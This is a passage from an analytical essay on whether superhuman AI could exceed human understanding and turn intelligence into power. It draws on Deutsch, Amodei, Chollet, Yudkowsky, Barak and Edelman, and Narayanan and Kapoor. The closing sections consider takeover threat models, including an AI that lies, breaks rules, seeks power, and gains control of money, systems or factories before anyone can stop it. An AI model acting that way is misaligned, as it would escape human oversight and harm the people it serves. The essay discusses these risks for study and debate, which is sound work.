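The physicist David Deutsch holds roughly that view. People who expect a large gap sometimes call it unbridgeable, as if a machine's ideas would be as far beyond us as algebra is beyond a chimpanzee. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that no idea is beyond us in principle. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some computers are universal, which means that each can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory.
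2. A person with a pen and enough paper is universal in this sense, since anyone can follow a program's instructions by hand.
3. People can also create new explanations, and no part of the world that has an explanation is closed to this process.
4. A machine could therefore think faster or remember more than people, but couldn't have an idea that people were unable to understand.

Deutsch calls people "universal explainers". DragonGod makes a similar argument and concludes that after universality "there's nowhere higher to jump to". Number systems offer a comparison, since we can write any whole number with ten digits and no cleverer notation could write more of them.

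Commenters objected that an ant's brain might also be universal if it had unlimited time and memory, yet nobody thinks ants can understand everything. The second step is also weaker than it looks, because someone who worked through a chess engine's instructions by hand would eventually find a brilliant move without understanding why it was good. The argument therefore depends on the third step, which is the hardest to establish. A system can be universal for one purpose and still leave something out. Ten digits are enough to write every whole number, for example, but writing one half requires new notation.

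Another commenter asked whether a person with an IQ of 70, 80 or 90 is a universal learner. If only people above some level qualify, the cutoff is hard to explain. But a definition that includes everyone who can hold a conversation would include people who may fail to understand quantum mechanics in a lifetime. The claim that people are universal learners is also hard to test, because nobody could recognise an idea that no person could grasp.

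Deutsch may be right about what is possible in principle, but his argument allows unlimited time. The Riemann proof has about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. Reading it at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take about 24 years. Alpöge and Claude produced it in about six weeks. At that rate they could produce some 200 more while someone read the first, so the reader would never catch up, even if able to understand each one.

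These figures overstate the length a human reader would need, because formal proofs spell out steps that mathematicians skip. The *de Bruijn factor* is the length of the formal proof divided by the length of the human one (Computational Complexity, 2026). If it were 20 here, the human version would still have 850,000 lines, or about 21,000 pages. But first proofs are often clumsy, and Alpöge expects massive simplifications. When OpenAI proved a weaker version of the hypothesis in October, it released a 199-page explanation.

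### Checking a proof that nobody understands

Mathematicians accepted the Riemann proof within a day, long before anyone could have read it. The proof was checked in Lean, which breaks an argument into small steps so that a program can test whether each one follows from the rules of logic and earlier results. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools first compared the theorem Alpöge had proved with the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and confirmed that they matched. It says several other programs then checked the proof itself. Techno-Science adds that the checks found no unproven assumptions, and that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated them.

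People had to check that the definitions and the final statement, a tiny part of the 17 million lines, meant what they should, and could leave the rest to the programs. Checking an answer can therefore be far easier than finding it, as with a sudoku. Other mathematicians can now safely use the many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, even if they never learn why it is true.

Checking a proof doesn't mean understanding it, however. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the result, as saying that "we just don't know what the proof is". Working that out may take months or years. Mathematicians want to know why a statement is true, partly because the reasons often help with other problems.

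A group can also verify more than any of its members understands. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a project to write a Lean proof of the prime number theorem, which gives the rate at which primes become rarer. The organisers drew up a "blueprint" showing the statements they needed and how these depended on one another. Software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend could then prove one piece without mastering the whole proof.

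All this requires a goal that people can state exactly. No program can check a cancer treatment or a peace plan line by line. Doctors can test a treatment on patients, but that may take years. To judge it in advance, they must weigh the reasons for it, which takes some of the same skill as devising it. Similarly, a club player often can't tell whether a grandmaster's sacrifice is brilliant or a blunder without working through the moves that follow. So people can use a machine's results in mathematics without following its reasoning, but in most other fields they will have to follow at least some of it or trust the machine's track record.

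### Whether tools close the gap

Some evidence supports Chollet's view that notebooks and databases can make up for a machine's better memory and speed. People can hold only about four separate items in mind at once, but they can pack more into each item. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions to players for five seconds. A master could replace about 16 pieces from a real game, compared with about four for a beginner, but did hardly any better than the beginner when the pieces were placed at random. The master had learned to see familiar groups of pieces as single items. New concepts help everyone pack more into each item, and a schoolchild who has learned negative numbers can easily do subtractions that once seemed meaningless.

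Towell's objection was that people can still think about only a few of a notebook's 500 variables at a time, but how much this matters depends on how the variables interact. There are

$$\frac{500 \times 499}{2} = 124{,}750$$

pairs of variables. At ten seconds a pair, a person could consider all of them in about two months of full-time work. There are also about 20.7 million groups of three, which would take almost 29 years. Good concepts can make most of those combinations irrelevant, but only after somebody has found the concepts.

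The mathematician Jonathan Keating's description of OpenAI's October proof fits Towell's objection. According to Hindustan Times, Keating said that people had already toyed with many of the ideas in the proof, but perhaps lacked "the courage or the foresight or the mental capacity" to put them together. Those people had notebooks, libraries and computers.

A computer could run through 20.7 million combinations in seconds, but then the tool is doing part of the thinking. If AI counts as a tool, people with tools will always match AI, because they can ask it for the answer. A better question is how much the person adds. In the Riemann proof, Alpöge added a good deal by choosing the approach, although he doesn't yet understand all the arguments. In correspondence chess, people add very little to the engine, since nearly all games at the highest level end in draws.

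People can also learn from tools and then do better without them. AI Impacts notes that top chess players learn from engines and that Magnus Carlsen called the program AlphaZero a "hero". But in 2020 the highest rating any person had reached was still Carlsen's 2,882 from 2014, despite six more years of training with much stronger engines.

Teaching may work better when people lack knowledge rather than mental capacity. One commenter on DragonGod's post imagined a medieval lord watching someone make gunpowder without understanding it. The lord could have learned the recipe in an afternoon if someone had explained it. So whether people can follow machines will depend partly on how well machines explain what they do, and mathematicians have so far found AI's explanations of its own proofs frustrating.

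## Whether a lead in intelligence becomes a lead in power

OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem without gaining any power over the world outside mathematics. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that what matters about AI is power, not intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate.

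A lead on a test can bring much less power than its size suggests, or much more. If a disease has no treatment, a doctor who always diagnoses it correctly saves no more patients than one who is right half the time. In slow chess, a lead of roughly 1,000 rating points is worth only about a knight, so a player with enough extra pieces can beat a much better one. A trader who correctly predicts whether a price will rise or fall 51% of the time is barely better than chance, but after 10,000 independent bets at even odds has about a 98% chance of being ahead. When the winner takes everything, as with some patents, a one-week lead can be enough.

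### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists use "marginal returns" for the gain from adding a little more of one input while the others stay the same. Extra pilots are little use to an air force that has run out of planes. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, applied the idea to intelligence in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He suggested asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. His essay lists five things that could hold back even a very intelligent system:

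| Limit | Example | What might loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones | Tests on cells in place of tests on live animals |
| Lack of data | Particle physicists have many theories but too little data to choose between them | A bigger particle accelerator |
| Complexity | Human metabolism has so many interacting parts that it is hard to isolate the effect of one | Precise tools, such as gene editing |
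| People | Trial rules, habits and governments change slowly | A better system of clinical trials |
| Physical law | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

Amodei describes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He expects limits other than intelligence to slow it down a great deal at first, and less as it finds ways around them. He rejects both the view that it would transform the world within days and the view that it would add very little.

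### Finding a drug

Suppose a company takes 30 years to find a drug for some disease. Its scientists spend nine of those years thinking, and 21 running ten trials one after another until a drug works. Thinking therefore takes 30% of the time and trials take 70%. *Amdahl's law*, which engineers use to work out how much one faster part will speed up a whole computer, gives the share of the original time that remains:

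$$\frac{T_{\text{new}}}{T_{\text{old}}} = (1-p) + \frac{p}{s}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the time spent thinking and $s$ is how many times faster the thinking becomes. Thinking ten times as fast cuts the total time by 27%. Even infinitely fast thinking cuts it by only 30%, to 21 years, because the rest of the work takes as long as before. A self-improving AI that sped up only the thinking would face the same 21-year minimum.

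The answer changes if better thinking also leads to better choices of what to test. Ten trials for each success means that a drug entering a trial has about a 10% chance of working. If the chance is $q$, the company needs $1/q$ trials on average, and each takes 2.1 years. With instant thinking, the totals are:

| Chance that each drug works | Trials needed, on average | Total time | Cut from 30 years |
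|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 21 years | 30% |
| 20% | 5 | 10.5 years | 65% |
| 50% | 2 | 4.2 years | 86% |
| 100% | 1 | 2.1 years | 93% |

The last row is the minimum, because the company still has to test the drug that works. Most of the saving comes well before the company can choose drugs perfectly, since one whose drugs work half the time has already cut 86%. Money can substitute for intelligence here. With enough patients and funding, the company could run all ten trials at once and finish testing in 2.1 years without getting better at choosing drugs.

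How far the success rate can rise depends on whether the information that separates good drugs from bad ones already exists. Someone better at interpreting published data would have skipped a drug that failed because of a side effect the data could have revealed. But if the failure came from something nobody had measured, even a perfect reasoner would have to measure it first.

Amodei thinks most progress in biology follows from a few discoveries, perhaps one major one a year, and that more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. The same people often make several such discoveries, and some discoveries come long after they first became possible. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. This delay is reasonable evidence that a shortage of good ideas was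 holding biology back. Repeated successes by the same people are weaker evidence, because a scientist who makes one famous discovery also gets the money and staff to make another.

### The atomic bomb and the computer chip

Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, is more doubtful. He treats the Manhattan Project as a test of what a country of geniuses can do in his autumn 2026 Korea Times column, *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*. Los Alamos, which designed the atomic bomb, employed many of the best physicists alive. But the historian Alex Wellerstein calculated that the laboratory accounted for 4% of the project's almost $2 billion cost, while 80% went on the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, told Congress in 1945 that there would have been no bomb without scientists, but that "if there had been only scientists,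 there also would be no atomic bomb".

But the scientists' work mattered far more than its 4% share of the cost suggests. In 1944 the physicists at Los Alamos found that plutonium from the project's reactors would start its chain reaction too early in the simple bomb they had planned. They solved the problem by designing a different bomb that used explosives to squeeze the plutonium. Without that idea, the plutonium plant would have been useless for making weapons. Even so, the scientists could not have produced a bomb without the plants, however clever they were.

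Mukunda also argues that each discovery makes the next one harder. The best-known measurement comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found that doubling chip density takes over 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. It also found research effort rising and research productivity falling across a range of industries and products.

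This is evidence of diminishing returns, but chip density kept doubling because companies kept hiring more researchers. AI could supply researchers much faster than universities can. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, the same budget would pay for 18 times as many copies of an AI after about two years, whereas the chip industry took decades to expand its research that much. The copies would still have to wait for factories to make and test their designs.

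### Chollet's argument from civilisation

In a 2017 essay, Chollet argued that a mind is only one part of a system that also includes its body, tools and culture. A brilliant person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read and would have spoken a language of perhaps 5,000 words. Even today, people with extremely high IQs don't take over the world. He concluded that a superhuman brain in a human body would probably achieve no more than a smart person does now. He also argued that building an AI takes a whole civilisation, so a single AI could not build a better one by itself, and neither could a single person. In the AI Podcast episode *François Chollet*, he accepted that systems can improve themselves, but said that improving one part makes another part the bottleneck.

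Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which his own research institute, MIRI, published. He objects that people differ too little from one another to show what a much better mind could do. Einstein's brain, he notes, was not a hundred times larger than average or 10,000 times faster. He also argues that the failure of the smartest chimpanzees to build rockets doesn't show that nobody can reach the moon.

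His main counterexample to the claim about civilisation is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. A single system can therefore sometimes outdo the accumulated work of a civilisation. But Go is an unusually easy case, because a computer can play millions of games against itself quickly and without doing any harm. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a similar program, AlphaZero, with self-driving cars. Both improve through a loop in which better performance produces better data. This process took a few hours for AlphaZero and more than two decades for the cars, because engineers can't let cars learn from mistakes that cause crashes.

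Yudkowsky also expects an intelligent system to look for ways around its bottlenecks, as people did when the world economy kept growing after 1200 instead of running out of wheat. He suggests that an AI able to design any protein could build its own biological machinery and stop depending on the human economy. That would remove many limits at once, but the AI would first need access to a laboratory, and early versions of the machinery might not work.

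A superhuman AI might use some methods that nobody can now foresee. Yudkowsky gives the example of showing plans for an air conditioner to someone in 1517, who wouldn't know how pressure affects the temperature of a gas and so couldn't tell that the machine would cool a house. This is a good reason not to treat a list of known methods as complete, but we can't tell from it how many unknown methods there are, or whether any of them would get around a seven-year trial.

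He does accept that bottlenecks reduce the gains. If AI researchers thought a thousand times as fast but still had to run experiments on ordinary computers, he guesses that progress might speed up only fiftyfold. Under Amdahl's law, even a fiftyfold speedup would require thinking to take up 98% of AI research time. Yudkowsky expects the researchers to switch to smaller and quicker experiments. The law assumes that the shares of work spent on thinking and experiments stay fixed, so it would then understate the gain.

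### Planning years ahead

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science, but to have a much smaller advantage in leading a company or a country, because a strategy may take years to work and depends on many unpredictable people. As with weather, a sophisticated forecast does no better than a simple one when it looks far enough ahead. They doubt that a firm run entirely by AI would have much of an advantage over a competitor with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers.

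Barak and Edelman's evidence includes cognitive tests that Swedish men took for the army. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors scored about 1.2 above, but the executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if the ability to process information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores. But the same data show executives' scores rising with the size of the firm, from about 0.4 standard deviations above average in the smallest group to 0.85 in the largest. The ability these tests measure therefore seems to matter in leadership too, and scores within the human range can't show what a much more capable leader would do.

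They also give a reason why long-range planning is hard to train. Suppose a system gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 99% chance of avoiding a dead end. It reaches the reward in

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

of attempts at a 100-step task, but in only about 0.004% of attempts at a 1,000-step task. Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. That is out of date, since it has produced much of the recent progress in language models, but nobody can run a ten-year business strategy thousands of times to see which version works.

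Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* gives evidence that people are not at the limit of long-range prediction. In a large forecasting contest, the superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. Most of the superforecasters had no special knowledge of the subjects, yet they also did better than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified data.

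Sotala explains expertise as a large store of patterns for recognising situations, plus the ability to simulate what will happen next. People's mental simulations usually involve only about three causes and six steps. One professor predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism, using only inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. Unemployment rose more slowly than he expected, because the government was less ruthless about closing factories than it had promised. A machine could add the government's caution to its model, along with thousands of other factors, and investigate several of them at once.

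Considering more factors may improve forecasts a good deal, since the superforecasters probably considered only somewhat more of them than their rivals did. But practice builds expertise only when it brings feedback. Sotala cites a review that found that weather forecasters and chess masters perform well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts perform poorly. A machine that plans over decades would get as little feedback as a person. The contest is therefore evidence for a useful advantage over months, but much weaker evidence for one in plans that take a generation.

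### Persuasion and control

Someone with little physical power can still get things done by persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They point out that subjects in persuasion tests often have nothing to lose by being persuaded, or are asked to give a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do anyway. Such tests can't show whether an AI could talk an employee into sabotaging a power station.

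Barak and Edelman compare persuasion to talking a dog out of a bone, where superior intelligence is of little use. But owners don't have to persuade their dogs, because they can control them with leads and fences and decide when to feed them. A machine that controlled people's money or computer systems might likewise not need to be especially persuasive.

### Copies and coordination

The sceptical arguments mostly compare one machine with one person, but engineers can copy a machine. Using an estimate that computing costs fall fourfold a year, Genewein and colleagues calculate that an AI workload costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. If one copy learned a useful skill, engineers could give it to all the others. A system only slightly better than an expert could therefore have a very large effect.

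Large groups of people often use their combined abilities badly. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played one game against thousands of people, who discussed their moves online with the help of four strong players and then voted. Kasparov won. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that slow human communication wastes much of a group's brainpower, and that copies of an AI could coordinate better. But it was a single game, and voting is a poor way to choose a chess move.

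Copies of an AI share the same blind spots, unlike a varied group of people, so a thousand copies asked to check an answer may all repeat the same mistake. They also can't make a single experiment finish sooner, although they can plan and run many at once.

### How quickly people hand over power

An AI could also gain power because people choose to rely on it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, as it did with electricity. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are more than two years old, and businesses may adopt software faster than they rebuilt factories.

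Safety concerns slow adoption further. One program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which didn't help it detect cases that doctors hadn't yet noticed. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that poorly controlled AI will usually be bad for business. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, and want to prevent capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

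Their account leaves out military AI, which they say needs a separate analysis. That is a large omission in an argument about power, because a government that fears falling behind a rival has a strong reason to hand decisions to an AI system before testing it properly.

### What each side has to show

Many of the bottlenecks in these arguments affect beneficial uses more than harmful ones. A long drug trial delays a cure, but it doesn't stop anyone from stealing money or breaking into a computer. Legal and social limits hold back only a system that respects them. Amodei makes this point when he says that an aligned AI, meaning one with the goals its developers intended, wouldn't want to break laws or harm people. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his later essay on risks, treats this same level of AI as raising concerns for civilisation. Someone can therefore accept that intelligence has diminishing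 returns without thinking that AI is safe.

People who predict a catastrophe have to show more than a large lead in intelligence. The lead has to cover abilities that bring power, such as hacking or raising money, and the system has to use them to seek power, for its own ends or somebody else's. It then has to gain control of enough factories, weapons or willing people before anyone can stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue on If Anyone Builds It that bottlenecks needn't stop AI near the human level, which answers one objection but doesn't establish any of these steps.

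Defenders will have AI too. Barak and Edelman argue that people would lose control only if AIs with long-term goals were far more powerful than people helped by AIs that lack such goals. That is the right comparison if the defenders' systems are reliable. They would add little protection if they shared the attacker's hidden flaws or goals.

Sceptics need to identify specific bottlenecks that would still constrain a system willing to lie and break rules, and that would give people enough time to respond. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that showing that most elaborate plans would fail isn't enough, because an AI needs only one plan that works.

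The sceptical case is strongest for nuclear weapons, because making the material from scratch takes large plants and a long time, and other countries have a good chance of noticing. It is much weaker for cyberattacks, which need no such plants and let attackers find out quickly whether they have worked. Safety from cyberattacks depends mainly on whether defenders can find and fix weaknesses faster than attackers can use them.
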